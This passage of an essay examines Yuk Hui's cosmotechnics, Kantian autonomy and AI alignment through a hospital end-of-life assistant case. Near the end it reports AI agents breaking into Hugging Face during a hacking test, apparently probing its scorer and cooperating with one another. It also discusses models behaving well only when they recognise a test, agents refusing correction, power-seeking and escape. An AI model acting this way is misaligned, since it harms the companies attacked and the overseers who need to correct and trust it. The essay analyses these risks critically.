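Kant mocked one kind of freedom by comparing it to that of a turnspit, a clockwork device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up. He thought that being moved by thoughts instead of springs made no difference if earlier events determined each thought. Lee applies this to AI, arguing that neither complexity nor unpredictability makes a model free. The model learns under an objective that it cannot authorise. Even if programmers give it the categorical imperative, it applies a law that they chose, and repeating the calculation does not make that law its own.

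Lee presents this as an objection to Hui, arguing that Hui moves too quickly from recursion to reflection and autonomy. But in the interview, published two days before Lee's essay, Hui said that a machine by definition cannot have moral autonomy. Roome also reads the book as setting firm limits. Lee and Hui therefore agree that machines cannot be morally autonomous, but Lee thinks Hui's theory of recursivity doesn't support that conclusion.

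The words "by definition" should worry both of them, because people also get their first standards from others, such as parents and teachers, and nobody chose the brain they reason with. If nothing that originates in other people's decisions can be autonomous, it is hard to see how a child ever becomes autonomous. Kant answered that human freedom belongs to the noumenal self, which is outside time and which we cannot experience. Someone who accepts this can believe in human freedom but cannot confirm by inspecting a machine that it has none.

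### Does alignment need a moral machine?

Kant also described a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the fair price because honesty is good for business, so his conduct agrees with duty but is not done from duty. Most alignment researchers would be content with a machine that reliably behaved this way. None of the three ideals that Jha and colleagues found in the literature requires moral agency. A system can do its task, avoid making social problems worse and stay under human control without giving itself any law.

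Some developers want their models to do more than behave safely. The 421 essay describes Anthropic's "constitutional" method, which trains a model on written principles, as having Kantian overtones. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic said it hoped its model Claude would be good and wise and would use judgement rather than a checklist. But it asked Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical views for now, because training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. An agent with Kantian autonomy might refuse correction on principle, so a safety researcher has reason to hope that machines do not yet pass Hui's test.

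Kant's peace essay gives these researchers some support. He wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent, because good laws would make their selfish aims check one another. On this point Kant asked only for conduct that institutions could secure, though Hui's readers would expect Kant to demand autonomy of machines.

But if the shopkeeper is honest only because customers would notice cheating, he may cheat one who wouldn't. Researchers have the same worry about a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test, so they care about what produces its behaviour and want a disposition that holds when nobody is watching. Such a disposition is more than outward compliance but much less than self-legislation. Hui's choice between imitation and autonomy leaves out this middle ground, where most of the technical work takes place.

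Roome says that alignment cannot substitute for autonomous moral judgement, and that alignment researchers need to hear this. Few of them claim that it can, so the warning is probably more useful to people who ask chatbots for moral advice.

### The mathematics of 2026

Progress in mathematics bears more directly on whether machines judge. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. A month later OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

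Euclid's proof that no finite list of primes is complete shows what such work involves. One multiplies the listed primes and adds 1. For 2, 3 and 5 this gives 31, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so some prime is missing from the list. Checking this is routine, but mathematicians have no general rule that would lead them to try adding 1. A machine that finds new proofs must find steps of this kind, and doing so resembles Kant's reflective judgement.

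The resemblance is incomplete because Kant reserved reflective judgement for cases without a standard of correctness, whereas a finished proof has one that Lean can apply. But the results weaken Hui's contrast between calculable and incalculable ends. "Find a proof that Lean accepts" is a clearly calculable end, and the machine still reached something that nobody knew. "Association of data" also seems a poor description of an argument in which every step follows from the last.

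Hui had partly prepared for this. In March 2026, in *The University Within the Limits of Automated Knowledge* (Hui, 2026), he accepted that generative AI might soon produce more knowledge than humans can, and thought that people should no more compete with it than try to outrun a car. He reserved two tasks for human reason: knowing its own limits and pursuing moral ends. He wants people to understand the limits of AI's kind of inference, then use AI for higher purposes, such as human flourishing. No theorem could refute that view, or Smith's claim that machines do not care about the truth.

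A better test is choosing which theorems matter. Mathematicians will have to decide which of the 722 manuscripts deserve their time, and Lean can't help them with that. The rejected results in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that machines were weaker at such choices in mid-2026. If a later model ranked new theorems and mathematicians came to rely on its ranking, Hui could still say that it had only calculated, but he would need a reason other than its being a machine.

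### A judge without company

Roome, who writes from practical theology, admires the book but finds its account of moral life "formal and solitary". Moral reasoning in the book happens almost entirely inside one mind. In his view, people acquire character and judgement slowly, through shared practices and under the pressure of real situations. He argues that the immediate danger is that an overburdened person will hand a difficult moral decision to a fluent system. Ministers, chaplains and teachers who do this may appear to behave well while their own judgement stays undeveloped.

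Kant is somewhat less solitary than this suggests, since in the *Critique of Judgment* he advised people to think from the standpoint of everyone else. But imagining other people differs from learning from them, so the objection still holds. Hui could have answered it from his own work. The Confucians in his 2016 book learned respect by handling ritual vessels properly in one another's presence, and the education of sensibility in *Art and Cosmotechnics* also requires long practice in a particular place.

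There is some evidence from medicine for the danger Roome describes. In 2025 researchers in Poland reported on doctors who had grown used to AI assistance in colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. A chaplain's loss of judgement would be harder to detect, because no later examination shows what he should have said to the family.

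## 2025–2026: Cosmotechnics tested as an account of value diversity

Hospitals could give part of the chaplain's and the doctor's work to an AI assistant that families consult when a parent is dying. People disagree about who should make the decisions then, so this case is a fair test of any theory of plural values.

In a hypothetical case, a 79-year-old woman has cancer that has spread. More chemotherapy might give her a few extra months, mostly in hospital, or she can go home with a nurse and pain relief. Her son and daughter are sitting by the bed with the hospital's tablet. In one hospital, the doctors have told her everything, and she will choose. In another, they spoke to her son first. He will choose for the family, and nobody has told her that she is dying.

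Real societies are more mixed. China's Civil Code requires doctors to explain serious treatment to the patient, or to close relatives when telling the patient is impossible or inappropriate. When Leslie Blackhall and colleagues surveyed 800 older people in Los Angeles in the 1990s, 47 per cent of Korean Americans thought a doctor should tell patients that they had a cancer that had spread, compared with 87 per cent of European Americans. The two groups differed a lot, but Korean Americans were also almost evenly split.

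### What each team would build

| Design | Where the patient decides | Where the family decides |
|---|---|---|
| Overton model | Gives her the case for each treatment | Gives the son the case for each treatment, and for telling his mother |
| Steerable model | Advises from the outlook she describes | Advises from the outlook he describes |
| Distributional model | Recommends each treatment as often as local people would | Does the same with different figures |
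| Localised model | Speaks her language and knows the local hospice rules | Also knows the polite words for dying, and addresses the eldest son |

The Overton model can't be even-handed in the second hospital. If the tablet displays the case for telling the mother and she reads it, she learns what her son wants kept from her, but if the designers leave that option out, they have sided with him.

A steerable model works well for a patient who makes her own decisions. In the second hospital it follows whoever is typing, even though the family might also dispute who should decide. The distributional model is worse because, in a population like Blackhall's Korean Americans, it would recommend telling 47 of every 100 patients their diagnosis, chosen at random.

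A model localised by retraining on local text would probably give the most useful answers, but it would still come as a chat window. One person types, an answer appears within seconds, and the software keeps a transcript.

A designer who took Hui seriously would begin with the window and ask what the system is for. A system meant to choose a treatment should compare survival times and side effects, while one meant to help a family look after a dying woman might spend more effort on who needs to travel home and what they still want to say to her.

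The designer would then ask what the system records. In the second hospital, a transcript would show that the son knew and his mother did not, and his sister's lawyer might read it out a year later. A system that kept no records would spare him that, but it would also hide the actions of a son who wanted the house.

Finally, the designer would ask whether a machine should have this task at all. Hui complained in 2023 that people want "to resolve all problems as though they were technical problems". When no doctor is free at three in the morning, an assistant could explain what a ventilator does. But the designer might leave it to people to tell the woman that she is dying, even if the software would phrase it better.

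Hui does not present these questions as a method, and a good palliative nurse would ask them without having read the *Zhuangzi*. They are useful mostly because they can be asked before anyone decides to build a system. Alignment researchers usually start after that decision and ask what values the system should have.

### Hui among alignment writers

In *some notes on value alignment*, Bashir takes from Hui's cosmotechnics the idea that alignment depends on earlier choices about how people conceive a technology. He admires Gabriel's search for principles that opponents could accept as fair, but he worries that Gabriel mostly leaves aside who controls the procedure for choosing them. That control matters more when people share no first principles, because then nobody can run the procedure from a neutral position.

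He cites Tom Mullaney's history of the Chinese typewriter. An engineer who thinks of a typewriter as a machine with a key for each letter will find Chinese, with its thousands of characters, unsuited to typing. Chinese typewriters instead had a tray of a few thousand characters, from which the typist picked one at a time. This supports Bashir's claim that a concept can limit a machine before anyone discusses values, although the difference here came from a script rather than a cosmology.

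Bashir also suggests that the question of whose values to follow might not have arisen in the same way under *tianxia*, which joined government to the order of heaven. That may be true for an official who accepted that order, but the Yellow Turbans, who expected a new heaven, raised the question through armed rebellion.

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) covers Hui's technodiversity in one paragraph of a discussion of monoculture. Her main example is scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany. Foresters raised yields by planting timber trees at regular intervals and clearing the undergrowth, but generations later the soil was poor and the trees fell to storms and disease. She thinks AI developers who optimise for a few measurable values could do similar damage to the practices that give those values meaning.

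Schmer-Galunder's idea of "thick alignment", a term she takes from Alondra Nelson, is more useful to the hospital. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid. A *thin* description covers only the movement, while a *thick* one includes its meaning. Similarly, the son's silence at the bedside may be a lie or the last thing he can do for his mother, and a log of his messages would look much the same either way. Schmer-Galunder admits that anthropologists learn to tell such things apart by living with people for one to three years, which is impractical for AI developers. She uses Hui to identify what a monoculture loses, but does not derive a design from his work.

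### Asking what people attend to

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Gabriel, do offer a mechanism in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They argue that a ranking of preferences leaves out people's reasons, while a written principle such as "be helpful" can mean almost anything in a new situation. They propose *thick models of value*, which constrain what counts as a value without specifying the values, much as a grammar constrains sentences without determining what anyone says.

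Their main example is *moral graph elicitation*, a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer, as well as which answer they prefer. The participants then judge whether, in that case, a person who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser. Each judgement is an arrow in a graph, and an algorithm uses the arrows to find the values that the participants' judgements favour.

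In the second hospital, the son might say that he attends to whether his mother is frightened at night. His sister might attend to whether their mother wants to settle anything. Suppose 100 other people divide evenly between shielding the mother and telling her. But 70 of them think someone who moved from shielding her to letting her decide how much to hear would have grown wiser, and 65 think the same about someone who moved from telling her to letting her decide. Both judgments favor letting her decide, so that option wins, whereas a vote between the first two options would have tied.

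This method improves on adding up preferences. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", and they leave open whether the method would work across larger and more diverse populations. The method also cannot guarantee a winner, because judgements about wisdom could form a cycle, as votes can.

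Cosmotechnics helps show what the grammar assumes. The interviews are meant to get behind slogans, and "follow Biblical teachings" counts as one. People who began by citing the Bible ended, on reflection, with considerations such as the girl's "personal relationship with faith and conscience". Many Protestants would accept that translation, but it leaves out the main point for someone who believes that scripture binds people whatever their conscience tells them. Similarly, if a son says "my father would have forbidden it", the interview might turn his obedience into a concern for family harmony.

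Edelman and colleagues give a stronger account of institutions than Hui does. They describe how a person's wish for connection becomes "daily active users" for a platform and then quarterly revenue for its investors. Hospital managers could similarly treat the dying woman's wish for peace as a way to free a bed, and an assistant that served those managers would recommend going home too often. One proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for many users at once and pays suppliers according to how much users' lives improve by their own standards. Nobody yet knows how to measure that improvement, but the proposal at least identifies who would have to pay for suppliers to serve a different purpose.

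### Living together without agreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues are closer to Hui in outlook, though they don't cite him in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they say they don't speak for it. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would agree on one ethics. They compare rejecting it to dropping Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which leaves a consistent geometry that suits curved surfaces. They find the axiom in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which is slightly unfair to him, since he wanted his procedure to stop if people's wishes did not cohere.

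Without the axiom, the question becomes how people can live together, rather than how to align AI with human values. The title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. On this view, courts, conventions and habits of compromise hold societies together even when people go on disagreeing. A sister who loses her case may accept the ruling because she respects the court, or because she can't afford an appeal.

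Leibo and colleagues draw four design principles from this. An AI system should take its context into account, including the place and people's roles in it. Communities should be able to adjust its norms. It should keep learning from approval and disapproval, and several overlapping bodies should have authority over it. Laukkonen and colleagues later adopted the same four principles. In the second hospital, the assistant would recognize that it was talking to an eldest son and follow the ward's norms. A regulator would limit what the ward could ask for. If the siblings quarrelled, an ethics committee or a judge would decide.

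The principle about feedback has a gap in this case. An assistant that learns from the family's reactions will learn to please the survivors, because the son can praise it or complain about it, but his mother can't object to its silence. She doesn't know about the silence while she is alive, and she can't give feedback after her death.

Leibo and colleagues' treatment of facts also raises a problem. They say that standards of evidence vary between cultures like any other norm, and they reject the distinction between fact and opinion in important ways. They add that better information could resolve some disagreements. The hospital example requires that qualification, because whether another round of chemotherapy would extend the woman's life does not depend on which hospital she is in.

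Cosmotechnics gives a reason to question the first principle. To know its context, the assistant would collect data on the family's roles, customs and religious holidays, and perhaps on who is in the room. Leibo and colleagues suggest safeguards such as processing the data on the user's own device. Hui's worry about systems that absorb whatever lies outside them would remain, because the device would still turn what happens at a deathbed into data. Leibo and colleagues' principles also leave open whether a community wants an assistant, since they cover only how it should behave.

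### Five questions for cosmotechnics

Before using a theory of value diversity, a hospital would want to know what the theory counts as diverse. Hui speaks of cultures, cosmologies and localities. The Los Angeles survey shows that culture would settle little, and the dilemma about thick and thin cosmologies still applies. Locality is the best of the three because Hui defines it by knowledge and training, so a hospital ward could be one, but he gives no rule for where one locality ends. Edelman and colleagues use a smaller unit, a value that someone holds in a particular situation. This unit is small enough to work with, though it may break up a way of life into pieces that make little sense alone.

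Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, object to treating groups such as "Western societies" or "Indigenous communities" as fixed units of preference. They would instead look at people's positions in a system, since a well-paid programmer and a content moderator in insecure work have very different dealings with AI, even in the same country. In the hospital, this would include people whom a cultural description leaves out, such as the foreign carer who sits with the woman every night and hears what she asks after her children leave.

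Somebody also has to speak for the unit. Hui's sources for Chinese thought are mostly philosophers, and his diplomacy would work largely through governments, but neither the philosophers nor the governments know this family. Zhang and Lu would give more say to those most exposed to harm, in this case the mother, but nobody can ask her whether to keep a secret from her without revealing it. The hospital could ask people years earlier, while they are well, how much they would want to know and whom they would trust to decide. Many people in the family-decides hospital might well name their eldest son. If the mother had done so, her son would have the authority to decide because she gave it to him.

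Cosmotechnics offers little help when values conflict. The daughter may have spent twenty years abroad and come to think that patients should decide, while her brother stayed at home. They grew up with the same cosmology, so appealing to it won't settle their disagreement. Edelman and colleagues would look for a more comprehensive value that both could accept. If there isn't one, Leibo and colleagues have the more realistic answer, which is to have a committee decide by a deadline.

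Success is hard to measure in this case. Most families will thank a polite assistant, so their ratings would mean little. Schmer-Galunder wants to protect what resists optimisation, and Hui would presumably agree that nobody can score a good death. But a hospital could still count some failures, such as patients who had said they would want to know the truth but whose relatives kept it from them. It could also check whether doctors had become worse at these conversations after using the assistant for a year. Hui's idea of a prosthesis that develops its user's abilities implies that they should have improved. His theory allows such tests, but he does not propose any.

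The last question is whether any moral rules apply to everyone. Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, points out that people have never agreed on one conception of the good life. They may still agree that hospitals should never do some things, such as withhold pain relief to save money or help a son hide a diagnosis so that his mother won't change her will. Hui's definition of cosmotechnics does not exclude even these practices, because a moral order can be cruel.

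The right response is less clear if the woman takes the tablet and asks the assistant whether she is dying. A minimum that forbids lying would override the family's arrangement, while one that allows it would leave her with no one to ask. Varshney's Hindu example would let a doctor lie to her, but it doesn't cover machines. The assistant could be forbidden to lie to her but allowed to offer to fetch her son or a doctor. That rule seems to respect most of what both hospitals care about, though it isn't neutral, because she will probably guess the answer from the offer.

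Leibo and colleagues allow for minimum safety limits that the provider of a base model maintains in every local version. This is workable, but it would leave a few companies to set the minimum for every hospital. Hui's criticism of a regional worldview that passes for a global one fits that arrangement well.

### Plural values and obedience

A safety researcher could accept all of this and still think it misses the main problem. Even if the family, the hospital and the regulator agreed on every rule, the assistant might break one. Laukkonen and colleagues, like many others, note that a model can learn a different objective from the one its developers specified if the two were correlated during training. For example, an assistant that learned to keep families satisfied would behave well until being honest meant upsetting them.

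In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI (2026) concluded in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that hundreds of agents had joined in during a hacking test and seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. People in either hospital would have called the attack wrong, so choosing between Confucian and liberal values would not have prevented it.

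Leibo and colleagues expect some AI systems to seek power and doubt that developers can train this out of each one. They would rely on institutions that watch AI systems, penalise them and keep any one of them from dominating. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes research with a similar conclusion, that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that different systems in an ecosystem could balance and correct one another. But imperfectly aligned systems could still be safe enough, as bridges are without being perfectly safe. METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face also gives a reason not to rely on numbers alone, since hundreds of agents, all from one company, cooperated when they might have checked one another.

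Someone sympathetic to Hui could use this to reply that the lack of real diversity was part of the cause. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) argued that a field with one dominant design has no alternative to switch to if that design turns out to have a defect. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) describes AI systems as converging on similar architectures, training regimes and evaluation criteria. The reply is plausible as regards the training method. Developers commonly train agents by rewarding high scores, and an agent trained that way may well learn to attend to the scorer. A field with other ways of building agents might have had one without this weakness.

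Whether diversity makes AI safer depends on how much harm a single failure can do. Suppose ten hospitals use the same assistant, and its design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw. Then there is a 1 per cent chance that all ten hospitals have a flawed assistant, and otherwise none does. If each hospital instead uses a different design with an independent 1 per cent chance of a flaw, it is almost impossible for all ten to be flawed, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises from 1 to 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

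This exchange is good for hospitals, because patients can go to the other nine while one repairs its system, but bad for an AI system that could do irreversible damage by escaping once. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues for more diversity. It concedes that open-ended search can bring unpredictability and misalignment, but expresses hope that AI safety would benefit in the end. Technodiversity therefore looks most attractive where failures stay local, but safety researchers worry most about other kinds of failure.

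The race between companies better explains what they let their agents do than what the agents did, since a slow laboratory using the same training could have had the same trouble. An assistant that cannot write to the hospital's records cannot falsify them, whatever objective it has learned, and a designer who asks whether a machine should have a task at all might leave that ability out. But if a rival sells an assistant that updates the records and books the hospice bed, the cautious designer's company will be under pressure to match it. The hospital could relieve some of that pressure by refusing to buy an assistant with write access from either company.
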